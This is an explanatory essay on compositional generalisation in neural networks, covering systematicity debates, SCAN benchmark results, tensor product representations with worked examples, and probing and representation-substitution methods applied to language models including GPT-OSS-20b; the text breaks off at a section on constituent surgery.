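# Why compositional representations in neural networks need not produce compositional generalisation

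## Structured representations and reliable outputs are two different things

Compositional generalisation is the ability to respond correctly to new combinations of familiar parts. A person who understands "cats chase dogs" also understands "dogs chase cats" without being taught it separately. Artificial neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, sometimes manage this and sometimes fail, and researchers have argued for almost forty years about why. Even if a network stores the words of its input and their positions in an orderly form, it may still respond incorrectly to new sentences.

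Suppose a network is trained to report who chases whom, and its training data includes "cats chase dogs" but not "dogs chase cats". It could encode both sentences correctly, with the chaser and the chased each in their proper place, and still answer that the cats are chasing when given "dogs chase cats". This is possible because encoding a sentence and producing an answer from that encoding are separate steps, and training has to get both right.

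### Encoders, decoders and held-out combinations

A neural network computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. The vector or vectors by which it encodes an input at some point in its processing are its representation of that input. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give a toy case: if "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" could be their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. Plain addition loses word order, though, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out identical. A network that tells them apart must also encode which word is the subject and which the object. Its representation is structured if each word and each position contributes in the same way whatever it combines with. (One way to build such a vector is the tensor product representation, which multiplies a vector for each word by a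 vector for its position and adds up the results.)

The encoder is the part of a network that turns the input into a representation, and the decoder is the part that turns the representation into an output. In one of the networks that McCoy and colleagues study, the encoder compresses a list of letters such as Q M Z into a single vector, and the decoder must produce the reversed list, Z M Q, from that vector alone. Many networks have no clear boundary between the two parts, and in those "decoder" means whatever later part turns the representation into an output.

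During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the right answers and adjusts the connections to shrink the difference. A network can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers also test it on held-out combinations, which they keep out of the training data. For example, they might train it on "cats chase dogs", "dogs chase birds" and "birds chase cats", then test it on "dogs chase cats", where every word is familiar but the pairing is new.

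McCoy and colleagues trained their networks on every combination, then fit an equation to the trained networks' representations while withholding some combinations from the fit, such as every list with C in third place. If the equation still works for those lists, the network must be combining letters and positions in a regular way. This is good evidence about the representations, but it doesn't show what the network would have done if its own training had lacked those lists.

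### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The modern debate began in 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Connectionism was the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn start from the observation that anyone who knows how to say in English that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. If people learned a language by memorising a phrase book, it would be common to know one sentence but not the other, because people could learn some pages and skip the rest. They call the absence of such gaps systematicity.

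Their explanation is that sentences have parts. Anyone who understands "John", "loves", "the girl" and the pattern that joins them understands both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". They apply the same reasoning to thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the two mental representations must consist of the same parts, and each part must mean roughly the same thing in both.

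Neural networks, as Fodor and Pylyshyn understood them, give no such guarantee. They described a network with one unit for "John as the one who loves" and another for "the girl as the one who is loved". Neither shares a component with the unit for "John as the one who is loved", so a network could have the first two units and lack the third. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought, although a network might implement a structured system.

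So the argument was about what inside the mind explains systematic behaviour. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, stress that nobody in 1988 was disputing whether a network could *behave* systematically. They illustrate this with a language of four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A plain list of the four produces flawless behaviour, but it doesn't explain why every speaker has all four sentences, when a list of three would have been just as easy to write.

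Fodor and Pylyshyn infer structured representations from systematic abilities. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an argument by the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa that the reverse inference fails, because a machine can build complex representations out of meaningful parts and still have no systematic relations among the representations it can form. Goodale and Mascarenhas describe a rule that shows how this could happen. If a grammar accepts only the name "Ann" in first position, the system can build "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" out of parts but cannot build "Bill introduced Ann to Claire". Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that such a grammar is needlessly complicated, so structure brings systematicity by default. That seems fair for a grammar that someone writes by hand. It is less reassuring for a trained network, where the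 training data and the learning algorithm determine which rule the network learns, and that rule may not be the simplest.

### From mental structure to test scores

The original question was about inner structure, but most later studies measure outputs, partly because nobody could inspect the inner structure of a mind. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, trace the move to behaviour through an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. In a language with ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred sentences, a speaker who combines names with predicates will say exactly the same things as one who has memorised a hundred separate meanings. Evans proposed telling them apart by teaching a new name in a single sentence and checking whether the speaker understands it with the other nine predicates. Machine-learning researchers now run much the same test on networks.

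*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced the best-known example, SCAN, a set of commands paired with sequences of actions. A network has to translate "jump left" into LTURN JUMP, or "jump thrice" into JUMP JUMP JUMP. Thirteen words and a small grammar yield 20,910 commands, each with one correct translation. Lake and Baroni trained 180 configurations of encoder-decoder recurrent networks, which read a command word by word.

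The best network got 99.8 per cent right when it was trained on a random 80 per cent of the commands and tested on the rest. In the add-jump split, the training set contained "jump" only as a command on its own, together with all the simple and composed commands for the other actions, such as "walk twice" and "run left". The test consisted of composed commands with "jump", which are trivial for anyone who knows what "jump" and "twice" mean, but the best network got only 1.2 per cent right.

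Lake and Baroni also measured how closely the encoder's final states for pairs of commands point in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means identical direction. "Run" was close to "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), but the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The encoder apparently did not represent "jump" like the other verbs, so in this network the problem seems to begin in the encoder. Low similarity only suggests this, since two vectors can share a useful component and still point in different directions overall.

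These numbers are out of date. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (Baroni, 2019) recounts that by 2019 better-tuned recurrent networks had reached 12.5 per cent on the add-jump split and a convolutional network had reached 69.2 per cent. All of these networks were small by present standards, so their scores are weak evidence about current language models. The pattern of errors is still more informative than the scores. The convolutional network translated "jump left after walk" correctly but failed on "jump left after run", although a network that had learned a rule for "after" should have got both right or both wrong.

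A fair objection to the split is that a learner that has only seen "jump" alone could reasonably conclude that the word is always used alone. Lake and Baroni tested this by adding some composed "jump" commands to the training set. With 8 of them, the network got 38.3 per cent of the remaining composed commands right, and with 32 it got 88.4 per cent. The network could generalise, but gradually and with many examples, whereas a learner applying a rule would have needed almost none.

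### How new is a new combination?

The gap between 99.8 and 1.2 per cent shows how much results depend on which combinations the researchers hold out. Hadley (1992) had already proposed a three-level scale for this in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*.

Weak systematicity covers new sentences in which every word occupies a position that it also occupied somewhere in training. A network trained on "dogs chase birds" and "birds chase cats" needs only weak systematicity to handle "dogs chase cats". Quasi-systematicity also covers sentences embedded in other sentences. The network can process "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", provided that "Tom" appeared in training as the object of a simple sentence such as "Jane saw Tom". Strong systematicity is the ability to handle a word in a position where it never appeared in training. Hadley's example is a child at the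 zoo who learns "otter" from "this is an otter" and soon afterwards says "this otter is chasing the other one", using the word as a subject for the first time.

"Dogs chase cats" can therefore be an easy test or a hard one. It requires only weak systematicity if "dogs" has appeared as a subject in training, but strong systematicity if "dogs" has appeared only as an object.

Hadley used the scale to argue that one impressive result showed only weak systematicity. Mark St. John and James McClelland had trained a network on 1,750 of 2,000 possible sentences, and it interpreted 97 per cent of the other 250 correctly. But each noun fills each position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. Training could have missed a noun in some position only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 test sentences, which is almost impossible if the test sentences were chosen at random, as Hadley assumed. The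 network had therefore almost certainly seen every word in every position during training. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) suspect that SCAN's random split also tests only weak systematicity. They read the add-jump split as an attempt to test strong systematicity, though without nested sentences.

### What success and failure can show

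Vegner and colleagues distinguish three situations in which a researcher may end up after such a test.

A network may behave systematically on a task that does not require structure, in which case its success is not evidence of structured representations. To test whether animals grasp "same" and "different", comparative psychologists showed them a pair of identical shapes and had them choose between another identical pair and a mixed one. Some animals turned out to be responding to the amount of variety in each set, which does not require grasping the relation. SCAN has a similar weakness. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) found that it does not always capture the kind of generalisation it was built for, and that models which do well on it do not necessarily do well at translating the actions back into commands.

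A network may also behave systematically on a task that does require structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that its representations are structured. Vegner and colleagues accept the behaviour as evidence of structure, but want researchers to confirm it by examining the representations. A network that succeeded on such a task without structured representations would refute Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument.

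It is hard to be sure that a network belongs in this group. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on many miniature languages and described it as perfectly systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas gave it 100 randomly generated queries in the kind of language Lake and Baroni had used, and varied which word stood for which colour. The network got 51 queries right under every assignment of words to colours and 25 under none. It had learned rules that repeat an item two to eight times, but could not learn one that repeats it once or nine times.

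Finally, when a network fails on a task that requires structure, its behaviour alone doesn't show why, because two quite different networks can give the same wrong answer. Suppose that two networks are given "dogs chase cats" and both answer that the cats are chasing. One has no structured representation of the sentence. It learned "cats chase dogs" as a single unit and has no parts to rearrange. The other correctly represents "dogs" as subject and "cats" as object, but its decoder learned from the training sentences to name the cats as the chasers whenever cats are present. More test sentences would only produce more wrong answers that fit both explanations. To distinguish between them, researchers have to examine the representations themselves, with probes (small classifiers that extract information from them) and causal interventions (edits that show whether the output depends on that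 information).

Vegner and colleagues compare this with an old problem in child psychology. An infant who does not search for a hidden toy may lack object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight, or may simply be distracted or uninterested. Linguists make the same distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Fodor and Pylyshyn also relied on it, noting that people follow complicated sentences better when they have more time or a pencil and paper. This suggests that people already had the knowledge but were limited by memory or attention.

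The comparison is limited because a child's distraction passes, whereas a decoder that has learned the wrong rule will apply it every time. But networks can be given something like the pencil and paper. Vegner and colleagues describe an experiment by Seijin Kobayashi and co-workers, who trained a transformer on tasks built from recombined hidden variables. The researchers could read the variables off the network's internal states, yet the network did not use them and failed on new kinds of combination. It succeeded only after they added a second network that took those variables explicitly as its input.

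A network can have a structured state and still produce a wrong answer, for several reasons. It may mark position in more than one way, so that its codes for "subject" and "first word" overlap and conflict when the subject is not the first word. The structure may be imprecise, or may hold only for pairings that appeared in training. The decoder may have learned a rule that fits only the training sentences. An early step may compute the right intermediate result in a form that the next step cannot use. Or the representation may correctly encode, in readable form, that the dogs are the chasers, without this information ever affecting the output.

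## How a vector can store a structure, and how the structure is read back

We need to know what a sound representation looks like to tell whether an error comes from the representation or the decoder. The most fully worked-out account is the tensor product representation (TPR), which dates from the late 1980s. A small TPR can be built by hand from vectors of two numbers, and the same example shows how a correct representation can still lead to a wrong answer.

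### Why adding vectors loses order

Adding the vectors for letters or words loses their order. If A has the vector (2, 1) and B has (1, 2), then "A B" and "B A" both become (3, 3), and later layers cannot distinguish them. Addition would also give 4 − 7 the same vector as 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" the same vector as "if Q, then P".

One repair is to give every pairing its own vector, so that A-in-first-place and A-in-second-place are two unrelated items. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky describes the simplest version in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, the short paper that introduced TPRs. This version has one unit for each element in each position. Most of the units are idle at any moment, and similar lists do not get similar representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised this kind of network. McCoy and colleagues doubt that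 large language models work this way, because a model would have to learn a separate vector for every word in every position.

### Binding fillers to roles

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, which began as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, Smolensky (1990) builds the code for a structure from reusable vectors. Each element of the structure, called a filler, has a vector, and so does each position, called a role. To bind a filler to a role, Smolensky takes the tensor product (also called the outer product) of their vectors, which multiplies every number in the filler vector by every number in the role vector and arranges the results in a grid. The code for the whole structure is the sum of these grids, Σ f⊗r, where f is a filler vector and r is the vector for its role.

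Let the first slot have the role vector r1 = (1, 0) and the second slot r2 = (0.6, 0.8). The list "A B" is then encoded as follows.

```
A ⊗ r1        B ⊗ r2          sum
2    0        0.6  0.8        2.6  0.8
1    0        1.2  1.6        2.2  1.6
```

The list "B A" gives a different grid, with rows (2.2, 1.6) and (2.6, 0.8), so the order survives.

The code for a list is the sum of the grids for its letter-slot pairs, so A in the first slot adds the same grid whatever comes after it. Replacing one first letter with another therefore changes the code by the same amount in every list. In McCoy and colleagues' equation for left-to-right roles, the code for Q M Z, minus the code for Q S, plus the code for V S, must equal the code for V M Z. An arbitrary code for lists need not satisfy this equation.

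A real network's state is a vector, not a grid, and its numbers rarely line up this neatly. McCoy and colleagues therefore use a linearly transformed TPR, W(Σ f⊗r) + b. The matrix W turns the grid into a vector of the right size and may also rotate or stretch it, and b is a fixed vector added to the result. They compare this transformation to measuring height in feet instead of metres, which changes the numbers but not the information.

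That comparison holds as long as later layers can undo W, but W can also compress the grid. When McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to small networks that process lists of letters, the filler and role vectors had 20 numbers each, so the grid had 400, and W reduced them to 64. After that much compression, exact recovery of every possible filler is no longer guaranteed.

Even without compression, the parts of a tensor product representation (TPR) are not visible in the result. The summed grid for "A B" contains neither (2, 1) nor (1, 2), so a decoder has to compute them. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* contrasts this with writing two vectors one after the other, which leaves both visible.

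### Role schemes

Before anyone can build a TPR, they need a role scheme, a rule that assigns a role to every element. McCoy and colleagues consider five for lists of letters. For the list Q M Z C, the roles are these:

| Letter | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbour-based | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | first | fourth from the end | (0, 3) | between start and M | present |
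| M | second | third from the end | (1, 2) | between Q and Z | present |
| Z | third | second from the end | (2, 1) | between M and C | present |
| C | fourth | last | (3, 0) | between Z and end | present |

In the bidirectional scheme, the first number counts the letters to the left and the second counts those to the right. In the bag-of-words scheme, all letters share one role, so the grid is the sum of the letters multiplied by a constant vector, which again loses the order.

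The neighbour-based scheme suits some tasks. Smolensky's example is David Rumelhart and James McClelland's model of the English past tense. The regular ending depends on the sound just before it ("buzzed" but "weeded"), so it helps if the code records neighbours directly. However, "aaa" and "aaaa" contain the same set of letter-and-neighbour pairs, so a code that records each pair once represents them identically. Left-to-right roles have a different weakness. If a network stores "ab" and "cd" at the same time by adding their codes, the result is identical to the code for "ad" and "cb".

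The role scheme also affects which combinations are new. In the lists Q M C and Z Z C B, the letter C is third from the left both times, so a network with left-to-right roles meets the same pairing twice. Counted from the right, C is last in one list and second-to-last in the other, and a network with right-to-left roles meets two different pairings. For lists of up to six letters there are six left-to-right roles, 21 bidirectional ones and 729 neighbour-based ones. A network that relied on neighbours would run into unfamiliar pairings far more often, even on the same training data. (Which schemes trained networks use is an empirical question, and the answer varies with the task.)

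### Reading a filler back

Unbinding means recovering a filler from the grid, given its role. It multiplies each row of the grid, entry by entry, by a chosen reading vector and adds up the products in that row. This gives one number per row, and together these numbers form a vector with as many entries as a filler vector. The operation is a readout, which is a decoder with a single linear layer.

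Using r1 itself as the reading vector for the first slot of "A B" returns (2.6, 2.2), which is A plus 0.6 times B. The 0.6 is the overlap between the two role vectors, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results: 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8. Smolensky calls this leakage "intrusion" and proves that reading with the role vector itself avoids intrusion only if the role vectors don't overlap.

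Reading the same grid with (1, −0.75) recovers A exactly, since the top row gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2 and the bottom row gives 2.2 − 1.2 = 1. This vector has an overlap of 1 with r1 and 0 with r2, so it keeps the first filler at full strength and cancels the second. The vector (0, 1.25) recovers the second filler in the same way.

Smolensky proves that unbinding vectors exist whenever each role holds a single filler and the role vectors in use are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Smolensky, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations*, compute the unbinding vectors by inverting the matrix whose columns are the role vectors and taking the rows of the inverse.

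With two letters, the naive reading does little harm. If the decoder finishes by choosing the letter nearest to (2.6, 2.2), it still chooses A. With three slots it can fail. Suppose that any two of the three role vectors overlap by 0.6, as (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.74) do to a close approximation. For the list "A B B", reading the first slot with its own role vector gives

A + 0.6 B + 0.6 B = A + 1.2 B = (3.2, 3.4),

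which is nearer to B. The decoder reports B in the first slot, although the state has A there. Reading the very same state with (1, −0.75, −0.51) returns A, up to rounding. So a well-formed state can give a right or a wrong answer depending only on how the decoder reads it.

Ordinary testing could easily miss this fault. Suppose all letter vectors are equally long and equally similar. In a three-letter list without repeats, the correct letter has a weight of 1 and each of the others has 0.6, so the naive readout always picks the right one. It could score perfectly on thousands of such lists and still fail on "A B B".

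The exact readout has a related limitation, because the unbinding vector for one slot depends on which other slots are in use. The vector that reads two-letter lists exactly, extended to (1, −0.75, 0), also picks up 0.375 of whatever is in the third slot. A decoder trained on short lists would therefore have to change to read longer lists exactly, even though A in the first slot contributes the same as before.

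A designer who knows the role vectors can work out the necessary operations by hand, without training. Smolensky and colleagues store facts such as "the apple is with John" and "John is in the kitchen" as sums of tensor products, and derive the operation that adds "the apple is in the kitchen". An ordinary network has to learn its readout from examples. Smolensky shows that a simple error-correcting rule can learn unbinding vectors, but the rule must be given those vectors as targets, whereas ordinary training supplies only the right final answers.

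### The price of similar roles

Exact unbinding also amplifies noise in the state. If every number in the grid is off by a small, independent random amount, the noise in the result is proportional to the length of the reading vector. The vector r1 has length 1 and the exact reading vector, (1, −0.75), has length 1.25, so exact unbinding makes the noise 1.25 times as large.

More generally, if two role vectors r1 and r2 have length 1 and overlap c, the unbinding vector for r1 is (r1 − c r2)/(1 − c²), which has length 1/√(1 − c²). Reading with this vector multiplies the noise by its length, which is 2.3 when the overlap is 0.9 and 7.1 when it is 0.99. If the overlap is 1, the two roles are identical and no readout can separate them. The naive readout doesn't amplify the noise but adds a fraction c of the other filler, so which readout is more accurate depends on how noisy the state is.

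Letting role vectors overlap saves space and can help a network generalise. Vectors with no overlap need at least as many dimensions as there are roles. McCoy and colleagues gave their 21 bidirectional roles vectors of only 20 numbers, so those vectors cannot all be linearly independent. Any one list uses at most six of them, which still allows exact unbinding if the decoder takes the list's length into account. Smolensky notes that if similar roles have similar vectors, a network can apply what it has learned about one role to the other. However, the overlap also makes the roles harder to tell apart.

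In large networks the problem may be milder than an overlap of 0.6 suggests. Smolensky calculated that if the role vectors point in random directions in N dimensions, the average intrusion of one role into another is about √(2/(π(N − 1))), or 0.08 for 100 dimensions and 0.025 for 1,000. By this estimate, a structure in 100 dimensions can hold about 13 pairs before the intrusions add up to the strength of the correct filler. Smolensky considers the estimate very conservative, because intrusions with opposite signs partly cancel. Accuracy falls gradually as more pairs are stored, with no fixed limit at which storage fails. But training shapes role vectors, and roles with similar functions may well end up much closer together than random ones.

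### Other vector codes

A tensor product is large, and binding it to a further role multiplies its size again. Several other codes, known as vector symbolic architectures, keep the bound vector the same size as its parts. Holographic reduced representations, for example, sum the tensor product's grid of entries along its diagonals, wrapping around at the edges. This compression makes unbinding approximate.

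According to McCoy and colleagues, all the major codes of this kind are special cases of the linearly transformed TPR, with particular choices of filler vectors, role vectors and W. A good fit between a linearly transformed TPR and a network therefore does not show which of these codes the network uses. Similar roles interfere with one another in these codes too.

### Does multiplication keep the parts independent?

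Martin and Doumas (2019), in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, argue that a brain that bound concepts by multiplication could not achieve the compositionality of human thought, because multiplication does not keep a role independent of its filler. In their example, "fuzzy cactus" and "fuzzy penguin" share the role "fuzzy", which is filled by the cactus or the penguin. People judge the two to be similar because both are fuzzy, even though a cactus and a penguin otherwise have little in common.

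In a TPR, the overlap between two bound pairs is the overlap of the fillers multiplied by the overlap of the roles:

(f1⊗r) · (f2⊗r) = (f1 · f2)(r · r).

If a phrase is coded by multiplying the vectors for its words in a tensor product, "fuzzy cactus" and "fuzzy penguin" have zero similarity whenever the vectors for "cactus" and "penguin" are orthogonal, even though the phrases share the role "fuzzy". *Grounded learning for compositional vector semantics* (2024) reports that Martin and Doumas consider addition more faithful to how people combine concepts. If each phrase were coded as a sum, the shared vector for "fuzzy" would make the two phrases similar.

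*The Proper Treatment of Symbols in a Connectionist Architecture* (Holyoak and Hummel, 2000) raises a related worry about networks that use one set of units for John as the lover and another for John as the beloved. Such a network does not represent that both are the same John. A TPR does better because it uses the same vector for John in both roles.

Defenders of TPRs can answer that the role and the filler are independent in the sense that matters, because a decoder can recover either one. Unbinding with "fuzzy" returns the cactus from one phrase and the penguin from the other. Smolensky points out that the procedure also works in reverse, so unbinding each phrase with its filler returns "fuzzy" both times. The shared role is present in the state, and comparing whole vectors is a poor way to find it. McCoy and colleagues provide some evidence from trained networks, where their equations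 usually extend to pairings they withheld from the fit.

The zero overlap also depends on the choice of filler vectors. If every filler vector includes an entry of 1, the grid for any pair contains a plain copy of the role vector, so "fuzzy cactus" overlaps with "fuzzy penguin". Addition has the problem this section began with, because the sum of "cats", "subject", "dogs" and "object" is the same whichever animal is the subject. An additive code therefore needs another way to mark which filler goes with which role. Some models of the brain use timing, with the units for a filler and its role firing together.

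These replies seem to answer the objection for storage, but it still has some force for learning. Suppose a linear readout of the whole grid starts with all its weights at zero and is trained on one fact about fuzzy things, using only "fuzzy cactus". Gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves the weights proportional to the grid for "fuzzy cactus". The readout's response to "fuzzy penguin" is then proportional to the overlap between the two grids, which is zero if the fillers have no overlap. Nothing the readout learned carries over to the penguin, even though the representation is perfectly structured and a different readout could have found "fuzzy" in both.

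## How researchers test whether a trained network's states are structured

Researchers do not know a trained network's role vectors in advance, or whether it has any, so they have to work backwards from its states. They can most easily show that a state contains some piece of information. They need further tests to show that the network uses the information, and still more to show that it encodes a word or a number the same way in different combinations.

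### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's state vectors while leaving the network unchanged. To find out whether a network encodes the subject of a sentence, they collect its states for many sentences, label each state with its sentence's subject, train the probe to predict the label, and test it on other sentences. If the probe does well, the states contain information about the subject in a form that this kind of probe can extract.

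A probe's accuracy can reflect what the probe itself has learned as well as how the network's states are structured. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the vectors preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. They therefore also train each probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because these labels are unrelated to grammar, the probe has to memorise them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

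Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. A linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer were almost equally accurate, at 97.2 and 97.3 per cent, but on the random labels the linear probe scored 71.2 per cent and the larger one 92.8 per cent. The larger probe's selectivity was only 4.5 points, against 26.0 for the linear one, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy.

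Control tasks are still a standard check, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. But a probe can easily learn random labels if the vectors clearly identify the words, so a high control score may reflect the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this problem with a prompt-based probe. The probe scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

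A control is more useful when it targets the shortcut that a probe is most likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when researchers patch it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as informative as before. All 50 main probes beat this control. A probe for grammatical subjects needs a similar check if, say, "dogs" is nearly always the subject in the sentences used, because the probe could succeed just by recognising the word.

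### Decodable information need not be in use

Even a selective probe shows only that information is available in a network's states, not that the network uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, since it never varied. A probe could still tell past from present in the states of one of these networks with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probe's accuracy was 82.9 per cent on a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

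Much of this information came from the word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent, still above chance and almost the same. They also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Although the "c" was noise, a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks encoded it less, so the networks may have encoded it because they had spare capacity.

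To test whether a network uses a property encoded in its states, researchers have to change the states and measure how the output changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) remove a property from the states of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and measure how well the model still predicts words. They train a linear probe for the property, delete the directions that the probe uses, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly, because the word it had to predict was visible in the input.

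| Property | Guessing the commonest label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

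BERT clearly depends on information about parts of speech. Information about where phrases start is also easy to decode, but removing it did no harm. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues examined, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removing the property. The damage from removing grammatical relations is less informative than it looks, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and deleting that many random directions was nearly as destructive.

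The finding about phrases is also limited because the figures in the table come from editing only BERT's final states. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which they examine in a separate analysis. When they hid the word to be predicted, as BERT's training does, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5.

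Another reason probes cannot settle whether a representation is structured is that their accuracy does not show whether a word contributes in the same way in different positions. Suppose a network has one arbitrary vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object", like the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. A linear probe could still learn to name the subject perfectly, given examples of every noun in that position.

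### DISCOVER: rebuilding the states from an equation

A more demanding approach is to write down an equation for a structured representation and check whether the vectors it produces can replace the network's own. *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method of this kind for small recurrent networks. McCoy and colleagues (2026) call it DISCOVER and extend it to large language models. For a network that reverses lists of letters, it works as follows.

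1. The researchers choose a role scheme, for example one that counts each letter's position from both ends of the list.
2. They fit a linearly transformed TPR, W(Σ f⊗r) + b, to the network's vectors. The fitting procedure adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the equation's vector for each list is as close as possible to the network's own.
3. They discard the encoder's vectors for a set of test lists and give the decoder the equation's vectors instead. The decoder gets no further training.
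4. They count the lists for which the decoder produces the entire correct output. One wrong letter makes the whole list wrong.

McCoy and colleagues trained ten recurrent networks to reverse lists, then replaced each network's entire encoder with the equation, using roles that count from both ends of the list. In every network, the decoder still produced the right list at least 99.98 per cent of the time. This result is more informative than a probe's, because a probe may use only a small part of a vector, whereas the equation has to supply everything the decoder needs.

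A TPR may fit a network's states poorly, because a network can in principle compute almost any function of a list, while a TPR can only add up one contribution per letter. In the 2018 study, none of the role schemes tested fitted a network that read digits in both directions and copied them back with 83 per cent accuracy. McCoy and colleagues could not tell whether it used a scheme they hadn't tried, some other kind of code, or no robust code for order. A failed fit is hard to interpret because it is evidence only against the schemes tested.

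Role schemes with more roles give the equation more numbers to adjust, but this doesn't fully explain the good fits. In the letter networks, 21 roles based on position fit better than 729 based on neighbouring letters.

### GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks

Large language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compute a vector for every token at every layer rather than a single vector for the whole input. McCoy and colleagues first fitted TPRs to language models' vectors for the full stop at the end of a sentence, but they had to train a separate decoder to read those vectors, which left open whether the language models themselves use the structure. They then ran experiments on GPT-OSS-20b, a model that OpenAI released in 2025 with public weights, using six tasks, each with its own roles. These experiments avoid the problem because GPT-OSS itself has to produce the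 answer.

| Task | What the model has to do | Example of a role |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Work out an expression such as 7 + −6 × 3 | Second number, negative, after a plus sign |
| Syllogisms | Choose the first of four conclusions that follows from two premises | Adjective on the second noun of the second premise |
| Code execution | Predict the result of a short Python function call | Second item of the list named y |
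| Passivisation | Turn an active sentence into a passive one | Noun of the subject |
| Tense change | Turn a past-tense sentence into the present tense | Adjective on the object |
| Question formation | Turn a statement into a yes/no question | Verb of the main clause |

Each prompt begins with instructions or worked examples that are the same for every problem in a task, and McCoy and colleagues left the vectors for that part unchanged. From the point where the problems begin to differ, they replaced every vector in all 25 layers with the output of an equation fitted separately for each layer. GPT-OSS then generated its answer from the substitutes.

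The most successful scheme assumes that each token's vector encodes that token and all the earlier ones. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" is the sum of three word-role pairs, one each for "the", "spy" and "helped". Each role combines the word's position with the position of the token whose vector encodes it, so "spy" can affect different vectors differently. Its role is "subject noun, as encoded at the verb" in the vector for "helped" and "subject noun, as encoded at the object" in the vector for "poet".

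With these task-specific roles, GPT-OSS performed almost as well as it did with its own vectors. The largest average loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector encodes only its own token did worse on every task, which suggests that the model accumulates information about earlier tokens as it processes the input.

The result for syllogisms is a little harder to interpret than the others. GPT-OSS solves only 76 per cent of them with its own vectors, against at least 94 per cent on the other tasks. The score measures only how many answers are correct, so the substitute vectors could score about the same as the originals while leading to different answers on some syllogisms.

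It is also less certain that the roles have to be specific to the task. In the three language tasks, a scheme based only on word order did nearly as well as one based on grammar. The grammatical scheme had slightly more roles (1,130 against 993 for passivisation), which could explain its small advantage. In syllogisms, though, the task-specific scheme did better despite having fewer roles (1,772 against 1,956).

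### Constituent surgery

Replacing whole vectors shows that the equation contains enough information for GPT-OSS to answer, but not that a particular term has the effect its label implies. Researchers test this by changing one term, a method that Paul Soulos and co-workers introduced in 2020 as constituent surgery.

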